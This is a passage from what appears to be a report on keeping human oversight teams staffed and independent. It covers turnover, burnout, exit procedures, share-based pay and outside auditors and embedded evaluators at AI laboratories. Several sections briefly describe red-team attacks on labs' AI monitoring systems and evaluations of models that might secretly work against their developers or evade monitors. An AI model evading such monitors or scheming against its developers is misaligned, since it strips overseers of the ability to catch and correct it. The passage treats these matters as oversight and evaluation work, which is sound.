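A team of the minimum size can't absorb the loss of two-thirds of a person. On Aurora's shift pattern, with 15% absence, staffing two seats around the clock takes 9.4 people, so a team of ten has only 0.6 to spare. When one position is empty, the other nine people have to be on the rota for about 44 hours a week instead of 42, and when two are empty, the other eight have to be on it for more than 49. Long weeks make overseers less reliable and give more of them a reason to leave.

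A team can also lose skill while its headcount stays the same. At 20% annual turnover, if three of the ten members hold the certificate for serious cases, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them leaves within a year. A replacement may start after four months but need much longer to earn that certificate. After three years, only about half of the original members remain. The newer members never saw the incident that led to a particular rule, and may drop the rule because it looks pointless.

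Departures can also come in clusters. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), a study of bank branches and hospitality departments, found that employees were more likely to quit when their colleagues were looking for other jobs. The table treats each person's decision to leave as independent, so it probably understates the risk of losing several people at once.

Research on whole organisations finds a weaker effect than this arithmetic might suggest. In *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw combined 110 independent correlations between turnover and performance and found an average of −.15. If both follow a bell curve, an organisation in the lower half for turnover has about a 55% chance of being in the upper half for performance. The correlation was −.15 for resignations and −.17 for layoffs, but only −.01 for dismissals,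 perhaps because losing a poor performer makes up for the disruption. Hancock, Allen and colleagues put the overall correlation at −.03 in another review that year.

The gap between the arithmetic and these averages comes partly from what the studies measured. In *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (2013), Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht found that turnover was more strongly related to outcomes close to the work, such as service quality, than to distant ones such as profit. Missed errors are very close to the work. An earlier study of 75 hospitality units, by Hausknecht and two other colleagues, found that turnover damaged service more in units with many newcomers, which fits the argument above, but also in larger units, which does not. None of this research followed an oversight team, and failing units may lose staff because they are failing. The case for worrying about turnover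 in a team of ten therefore rests mainly on the positions left unfilled.

### Why people leave different kinds of oversight work

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, view violence and abuse for much of the day. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes how large technology companies outsource this work to subcontractors, where moderators judge each item within seconds and often get no counselling. A 2022 *Time* investigation found that moderators working for a Facebook contractor in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance to demand safer conditions.

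Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) found in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* that moderators who saw distressing content more often had more psychological distress. Supportive colleagues and feedback about the importance of the work appeared to soften the effect. The study surveyed moderators only once, so it can't show that exposure caused the distress. Reviewers at AI laboratories are probably better paid, but those who read conversations about planned attacks face some of the same material.

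Security analysts, who monitor computer networks for break-ins, most often complain about the number of alerts. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed analysts who said they spent much of their time on alarms with harmless causes. A 2025 workforce survey by ISC2, which sells training and certificates to security professionals, found that 47% of respondents felt overwhelmed by their workload and 48% felt exhausted by trying to keep up with new threats. ISC2's business benefits from reports of a strained profession, but its figures agree with what researchers have observed firsthand.

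For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues placed a researcher inside a corporate security centre for six months. They described a vicious circle in which managers who doubted analysts' skill gave them little freedom, and the analysts, restricted to routine work, had no chance to improve. They concluded that promoting people out of the job treats only a symptom. An oversight team could fall into the same circle if it keeps new members on the simplest requests for a year.

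In control rooms the main problems are monotony and shift work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* warns that long periods of monitoring can also detach experts from the work they trained for. A radiologist who now mostly confirms a tool's answers may regret no longer interpreting scans themselves. The best evidence on shift length comes from nursing. Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 31,000 nurses in 12 European countries and found that those working shifts of 12 hours or more had 29% higher odds of wanting to leave because of dissatisfaction than those working eight hours or less. Nurses may choose long shifts for reasons that also affect whether they stay. Still, a company with 12-hour shifts, such as Aurora, should compare its resignations with those among staff on shorter shifts before assuming that longer blocks of days off make up for the long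 days.

Remote assistants have a further reason to look for other work, because the need for them shrinks as the system improves. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that the paths its agents review can become training data that reduces the need for assistance. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and says that staffing "will change accordingly". None of the seven companies gave the senator a turnover figure.

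### Safety staff who left AI laboratories

People who leave safety work at AI laboratories often say they disagree with their employer. Most known cases were announced by the people who left, so they overrepresent those with a public complaint. Few of these people belonged to an oversight team in the strict sense, but many built the rules and tests that such teams depend on.

A team needs a second deputy because the person covering for one leaver can leave too. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, would leave at the end of the year. Her team was to report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, until the company found a successor, but he left in July 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, his departure followed a reorganisation that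 placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. The reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research leader. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's role.

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned after three and a half years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes his essay in *The Atlantic*, which criticises the company for releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wants precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* adds that he called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking. OpenAI replied that it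 pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply doesn't address his complaint that launches follow each other too quickly to leave enough time for care. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and the two sides dispute the reasons.

Anthropic has had fewer public resignations of this kind. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026, the same week as safety staff at OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that it was hard to let values govern actions and that there was pressure to set aside what matters most. These statements are too general to show which decision he objected to, if any.

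Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he wasn't an overseer. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

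Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning and stayed. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Disagreement with the employer is evidently common among people who stay, so it alone can't explain why others leave. Employees may stay because they can say such things openly, or because they think they can do more from inside.

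The safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was tiny before anyone left. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said it had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using the Grok chatbot to build a cyberweapon. At 20% annual turnover, a team of three has about an even chance of losing at least one member within a year.

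In January 2026 Grok caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Three people with safety roles had left in the preceding weeks without giving reasons, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*. The site is obscure, and its count is hard to reconcile with a safety team of two or three unless the two accounts define the team differently. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's claim that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever". Musk attributed some of that winter's departures to a restructuring meant to improve speed. In June another former employee, an engineer, alleged that he was fired after raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

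More staff might not have prevented the scandal, because even a team of 30 would only have produced more warnings if it lacked the power to stop a feature. Safety teams at X, the social network where Grok runs, had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce such images, and The Independent reports that xAI's safety staff were also ignored. After the outcry, xAI advertised new safety jobs, according to heise online's *Media report*. The people it hires will need the power to stop a feature.

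SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. This corresponds to yearly turnover of about 11% and 18%. The estimates may be inaccurate because they come from public career profiles, which people update late or not at all, and SignalFire promotes the data to the start-ups it funds. They also cover whole companies, so a laboratory could keep 80% of its staff and still lose half of its safety team.

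### What employers can change

Efforts to keep members can start with pay and the employment contract. Interiano says Aurora employs its remote assistance specialists directly and makes them eligible for an annual bonus, shares and benefits. Tesla also employs its operators directly. In its letter, Waymo mentions no comparable benefits for its vendor-supervised agents in the Philippines.

A vendor can replace people quickly and has other staff to draw on when demand rises. But Waymo may never learn why an agent left, and the vendor has little reason to disclose frequent resignations. A client can partly address this through a contract that requires the vendor to report turnover every month, provide the same counselling as the client does, and let the client interview leavers. The EDPS recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours as the basis for effective oversight, though it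 supports this with the example of content moderation rather than a test. Heavey and colleagues found lower turnover where employers invested more in their staff, but companies that treat people well may also differ in other ways.

Some cheaper ways of keeping people have been tested in trials. *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) describes a field experiment at an Indian outsourcing company whose employees answered customers' requests by phone and chat. Some new hires spent an hour of their first day discussing their own strengths and how to use them in the job. Over the next six months, turnover was 47% higher among new hires who received only the usual introduction than among those who had the discussion. Vendor-run remote assistance is similar enough to make the idea worth copying, especially since it takes only an hour.

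Working partly from home also helps keep members. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) assigned 1,612 employees of a Chinese travel company to work either full-time in the office or two days a week from home, and resignations fell by a third in the group allowed to work from home. Few oversight teams can let people work from home while on duty. Zoox, for example, forbids assistants to take sensitive information out of the operations centre. But overseers could still spend perhaps one day a fortnight at home on training, write-ups and reviews of cases that contain no private data.

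Managers can reduce workload by hiring, but in alert-heavy jobs, removing useless alerts is often better. If an overseer handles 200 alerts a shift and 150 come from one badly set rule, fixing that rule reduces their workload more than adding a colleague would. Sundaramurthy and colleagues recommend giving analysts time to improve their own tools, which also builds skill. They didn't test whether this keeps people in the job.

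Promotion within the team gives members a reason to stay. They can move from routine requests to serious cases, then to training others or reviewing monthly patterns. At Waymo, agents in the Philippines lack part of this path because the Event Response Team works only in the United States. May Mobility prefers assistants with a degree related to autonomous vehicles, who will probably want to become engineers before long. A six-month rotation into engineering would let them try the work and help fix faults they had seen as assistants. The team would be one person short during the rotation, and returning members shouldn't be the only ones checking their own fixes. This recommendation has not been tested in a trial.

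Employers usually give counselling too little thought. Waymo has a Wellness & Resilience programme that assesses its agents' mental health and whether they are overloaded. Such assessments are useful only if someone then changes people's work. Many employers send staff to a single session with a counsellor after a disturbing event. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that one such session prevents post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial people who had the session were worse off a year later. Voluntary support over a longer period is a safer choice. Reducing exposure to disturbing material may help more. In a live review operation at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that showing images in grey eased the emotional impact on reviewers, while blurring them completely made the work harder. The study measured reviewers' mood, so it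 doesn't show whether these changes affect resignations.

Overseers also want to know that someone acts on what they find. Adam Grant and colleagues (2007) studied university fundraisers, some of whom spent a few minutes with a student whose scholarship the calls had paid for. A month later, those callers were spending more than twice as long on the phone. The experiment measured effort, and nobody seems to have tested whether such feedback helps keep overseers on a team. A team can give its members similar feedback through a monthly list of the faults they reported, showing which ones the engineers have fixed and why the rest are still open. If the number of open faults only grows, the list will do harm, and better feedback won't solve the underlying problem.

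When fixes reduce the need for overseers, the company should tell the overseers early what will happen to them. Aurora has already retrained former vehicle operators as specialists. It could promise to retrain the specialists for new roles too, which would make them less afraid that doing their work well will eliminate their jobs.

### From notice to last day

Suppose an experienced overseer gives four weeks' notice and the replacement won't be ready for four months. The two will never work together, so the leaver has to hand over to someone already on the team. Each member should therefore have a named understudy long before anyone resigns. The understudy should take over the leaver's open cases in the first week of the notice period, while the leaver is still there to answer questions.

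In the second week, the leaver writes down what only they know. A general handover document tends to repeat the manual, so it is better to write about specific cases. The leaver picks the ten hardest decisions of the past year and records what made each one hard, whom they called and what they would do differently. They should also check that the decision log includes every exception still in force. The understudy then works through a few similar cases using only these notes. If the understudy gets stuck, the leaver still has two weeks to add what is missing.

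A departing member's access should end with their last shift. The American standards agency NIST, in its catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), tells organisations to disable a leaver's accounts within a set time, collect keys and badges, and keep access to the records the person controlled. Finding all of a leaver's access is difficult. An overseer who has been there for five years may have a login at a vendor, a shared password, a place in an emergency chat group and permissions left over from an old project. If the team updates a list whenever it grants access, this takes minutes; otherwise, someone has to reconstruct five years of permissions.

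A person who resigns amicably can keep handling ordinary cases during the notice period, but doesn't need the power to change rules or permissions. Someone who is dismissed should lose access during the dismissal meeting, since sabotage often follows a bad event at work. Leavers will still remember what they learned, so the team should change shared codes and the signal that members use to report a threat, and replace any seeded tests that the leaver helped to write.

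People often give polite answers in exit interviews. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons people gave when leaving one employer with the reasons they gave 18 months later. On leaving, 38% named pay and benefits and 4% named their supervisor, but later 12% named pay and 24% named their supervisor. This is one old study, but the explanation is easy to believe, because people who need a reference have reason not to criticise the person who will write it. Someone outside the team should hold the interview and call again after a year. The interviewer should ask why the person is leaving, and also which errors the team is probably missing and which reported faults nobody fixed, because a person who is leaving has less to lose by answering than those who stay.

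When a member leaves, a trained reservist can fill the position until a replacement is ready. With ten positions, 20% annual turnover and a four-month gap, at most one position is empty about 86% of the time, and at most two about 97% of the time. Two reservists with current certificates would therefore cover nearly every vacancy, though not absences through illness as well. Former members who moved to other jobs in the organisation are good candidates. Reservists need the same vetting and renewal tests as everyone else, and their access should stay off until the team calls them in.

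### When someone should go

A team can have low turnover and still fail to oversee its system. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records between 2016 and 2019 and sent debt notices when they differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume. Even if the agency had kept every one of those reviewers, many notices would still have gone out without a proper check.

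The organisation shouldn't try to keep an overseer who still misses the same kind of error after retraining, or one the material is making ill. It should offer an overseer who is ill another job at the same pay, because people will hide their symptoms if leaving the team means a pay cut. Someone who has stopped caring whether the system makes mistakes should also move on, even if their test scores are still good.

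A member who thinks the organisation is acting recklessly is a harder case. That person may be the most careful checker on the team, and losing them leaves the work to people who worry less. The organisation should try to keep them by answering their objection, not by paying them to drop it. If it can't answer, the member may do more good by resigning than by staying. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", because that makes it harder to hire and keep talent. The threat of resignation only works if people sometimes resign. But a member can resign only once, and after leaving they can no longer stop anything the organisation does.

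### Shares and independence

Companies pay employees partly in shares to retain them, but this can also discourage them from speaking out. Shares usually vest over several years, so employees own them only if they stay until set dates. According to NDTV, Coxon left two months before his were due to vest. Zvi notes in *AI #195*, a newsletter issue from the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, so he evidently still held some. Before the listing, Nolan reported that it could value the company at nearly $2 trillion. At that valuation, few employees could ignore how much money they would lose by resigning.

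Overseers can feel this pressure even if nobody threatens them. Suppose an overseer has $300,000 in shares that vest next year, and believes that objecting to a launch adds 5% to the chance of losing their job before then. The objection has an expected cost of $15,000. If the delay also lowers the share price by 2%, they lose another $6,000. An honest person may object anyway, but the way the organisation pays them means they can expect to lose about $21,000 by doing so.

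There is some evidence that stock options discourage employees from reporting misconduct. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found that American companies granted ordinary employees more stock options in periods when they were misreporting their accounts. The companies that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. The study shows an association and concerns financial fraud, so it gives only indirect support for the worry that options would discourage employees from reporting AI safety problems.

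The conflict is small for an Aurora specialist, whose advice to one truck won't move the share price, but serious for anyone who can delay a model's release. The organisation could give those few people cash of similar value instead of shares, paid if they stay for a set period, regardless of what the company is worth at the end. If it does use shares, monthly vesting is better than yearly because an employee is then never a few weeks away from receiving a large sum.

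Exit agreements can undo these precautions. NDTV notes that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign one that would have stopped him from speaking about his concerns. The agreement put his vested shares at risk, and OpenAI dropped such terms after the press reported them. People who leave should keep everything they have already earned. In return, the organisation only needs them to promise to protect specific secrets, which it should list in writing before their last day.

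## What outside advisers and auditors add

Outside advisers and auditors have no unvested shares in the organisation and no promotion to lose, so they can raise problems that an overseer might keep quiet about. They may also notice habits that a close team no longer sees. But they need the organisation's permission to examine its work, and it often pays them, so they can have reasons to hold back too.

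Organisations use outsiders in three roles. Advisers help with hard cases and with the rules. Auditors compare the team's practice with a written standard. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and can look for problems that no standard mentions.

Outsiders could have helped Waymo with the school bus question that its agent got wrong in Austin. An experienced bus driver serving as an adviser could have warned Waymo that passing traffic doesn't mean a bus has finished loading. An auditor could have checked whether every agent who answers such questions had passed a test on school bus laws. An embedded evaluator could have drawn 200 past school bus requests from the logs and counted the wrong answers. Waymo's own staff could do all of this, but people tend to test for the problems they already know about.

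### Advisers for hard cases

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) points out that any one organisation would find it hard to hire leading experts in every subject that matters for AI safety. A team of ten cannot do it. Its reviewers may need a psychiatrist for one case and a lawyer who knows Canadian privacy law for another, and neither would have enough to do as a full-time member.

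Advisers help mainly by telling the team when a rule is wrong. Auditors seldom do this, because they take the rules as given. Auditors of the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, might well have found that the reviewers applied OpenAI's threshold correctly, but they probably would not have questioned the threshold itself, which OpenAI later loosened with advice from experts.

OpenAI also consults clinicians about users in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists, more than 170 of whom helped by writing model answers, grading ChatGPT's replies or commenting on its approach. When clinicians graded the same replies, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Two experts will therefore disagree on roughly one case in four, and a team that asks only one of them will mistake a personal opinion for the professional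 view. The most serious cases are worth putting to two advisers separately, because a disagreement between them probably means there is a gap in the team's rules.

In October 2025 OpenAI also set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and said it remains responsible for its own decisions. This arrangement is normal for advisers, but it lets a company ignore them, as Ofqual could ignore its advisory group in 2020. An easy safeguard is to require a written reply to each recommendation within a month, with reasons for any refusal.

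Advisers see only the cases that someone brings them, so they miss mistakes in cases that reviewers closed without escalating. The team can add 20 closed cases, chosen at random, to each month's referrals. If reviewers had made mistakes in 5% of closed cases, each month's sample would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one.

### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed the programme's training and how it carries out its procedures, and watched operations on site for several days. Waymo says they confirmed that its policies and practices follow the best practice for remote assistance written by AVSC, an industry consortium.

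TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case, the company's formal argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. It reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. Waymo mentions no interviews with remote assistants, although they are the most likely to know which procedures their colleagues skip.

The audit is better evidence than the letters to the senator because outsiders watched the work. It supports Waymo's claim that its procedures exist and that people followed them during the visit. But it doesn't show how often agents answer wrongly. A crew that answers 1% of requests wrongly and one that answers 5% wrongly would both pass if they had the right courses, manuals and escalation routes. Waymo's announcement gives no error rate and doesn't say how many agents the auditors observed.

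The violation in Austin happened in January 2026, after the audit. The auditors could still have been right, because an agent can complete every course and still misjudge a bus. For the same reason, the public can't learn from an audit of procedures how often agents make such mistakes.

A short visit also misses rare events. If something happens once a month on average, an auditor who stays for three days has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Agents who know an auditor is behind them will probably be more careful than usual.

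TÜV SÜD could have measured errors directly, without staying much longer, by using five recorded requests as seeded tests for each of 70 agents. If all 350 answers were correct, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate for those kinds of request was under 1%. They would have to choose the recordings themselves and keep them from Waymo's trainers, so that the agents couldn't practise on them beforehand.

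It also matters who wrote the standard. An industry consortium knows the work well, but its members have little reason to write a standard they would fail. TÜV SÜD has assessed three of Waymo's programmes and presumably hopes to assess more. These facts don't show that the audit was lenient, but they are reasons to want numbers that another auditor could check.

### Why evaluators moved inside AI laboratories

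Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety evaluator, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds when a monitor finds something worrying, neither of which an evaluator can learn by prompting the model.

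Some earlier reviews did look at a company's internal evidence. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers learn a lot this way, but they have to know what to ask for. If a company doesn't mention that its monitors skip one type of session, a reviewer at a distance may never think to ask.

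The best evidence that insiders miss things comes from outsiders' attempts to break AI monitoring systems. METR lists two from 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one person each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". The two exercises took nine person-weeks in total. They don't show that outsiders are better than employees at finding vulnerabilities, because no employees had the same three weeks free of other duties. Even so, any team that relies on automated monitoring should want someone to try to break it.

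GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that AI companies give outside evaluators access now, starting with how the companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents work under, and whether the models behave as intended. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment matters for a small oversight team because the team can lose a fifth of its members in a year, and a year-old report may describe people who have left.

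### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its first terms on 15 October. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes three tiers:

- At the first, an evaluator makes a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
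- At the second, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public.
- At the third, the evaluator has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

METR has the third kind of access. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Excluding customer data protects users' privacy, but it probably prevents METR from rechecking decisions about individual customers' accounts. Another outsider would have to do that, perhaps using records with names removed.

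Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

The tiers let a company learn whether it can trust a newcomer before sharing everything, much as interim certification does for a new overseer. But the company also decides who moves up. SecureBio may get more access after its current review, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Having a neutral body decide promotions, or promoting any reviewer whose first review is competent and secure, would remove that pressure.

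Evaluators had to bargain for these rights. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

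### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

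The objection is strong. If Faculty found that Anthropic's overseers routinely missed dangerous behaviour, the finding could hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. The evaluators would know this without any instruction from Accenture. Accenture does have far more staff than the non-profits, which is an advantage because the work needs many people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports.

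Anthropic defends direct payment as a response to urgency, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In the meantime, it could give Faculty work that requires little judgement, such as running seeded tests that a non-profit has designed and will partly repeat. A conflict of interest does the most harm when an evaluator must decide whether a problem is serious enough to mention.

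### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the company's four assessors, whose tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time inside OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
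| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Not announced | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

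METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't yet settled its scope. The test would most directly concern the people who oversee OpenAI's agents.

Some of the terms are good. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential.

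Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's executives and will receive the unredacted report.

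Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the agreements fall short of that, as Transluce itself says. Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, although it may suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the largest gap for anyone who wants to know how well OpenAI's overseers work.

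OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI controlling both who the evaluators are and whom they interview. Vetting outsiders before they see sensitive systems is normal, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Choosing the interviewees is much harder to defend, because it lets the company avoid the employees who know about a problem.

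Suppose three employees out of 100 know that night-shift reviewers close cases without reading them, and an evaluator interviews 15 people. If the evaluator picks names at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the three is 39%. If a manager who wants to hide the problem picks the names, the chance may be zero. If all 100 employees can approach the evaluator in confidence, the evaluator can learn of the problem as long as one of the three is willing to report it.

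Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and gossip can be unfair. In the example above, an evaluator with access to the logs could see that the night shift closes long conversations in four seconds, while one without access would need the company's confirmation to publish that finding.

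### What evaluators leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction works in practice. The report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about oversight, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the project is separate from the embedded programme. The investigation took 11 weeks and drew on staff interviews and informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

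McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have helped other companies go faster, which would add to the danger. He may be right about these details. A report on oversight should usually have fewer redactions, because knowing a miss rate or a staffing gap doesn't help a competitor build a model. Details of how to get past a monitor are an exception, at least until the company has fixed the weakness.

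Evaluators may also soften a report before anyone redacts it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but an evaluator who depends on being invited back still has a conflict of interest.

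The same investigation had so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who rely on AI to read logs are therefore overseeing AI systems themselves, and they should run seeded tests on their agents and report the miss rate.

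Outsiders can be a security risk too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company has good reason to make outside evaluators work on company devices and to vet them like members of the oversight team.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Much of this argument depends on the assumption that auditors go easier on clients who choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

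The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under different rules for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central pool at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

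Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did, so the auditors had hidden at least seven of every eight violations. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some of them were also auditing factories under the old rules at the time and still filed false readings there, so it is unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest people. Factories under the new rules responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

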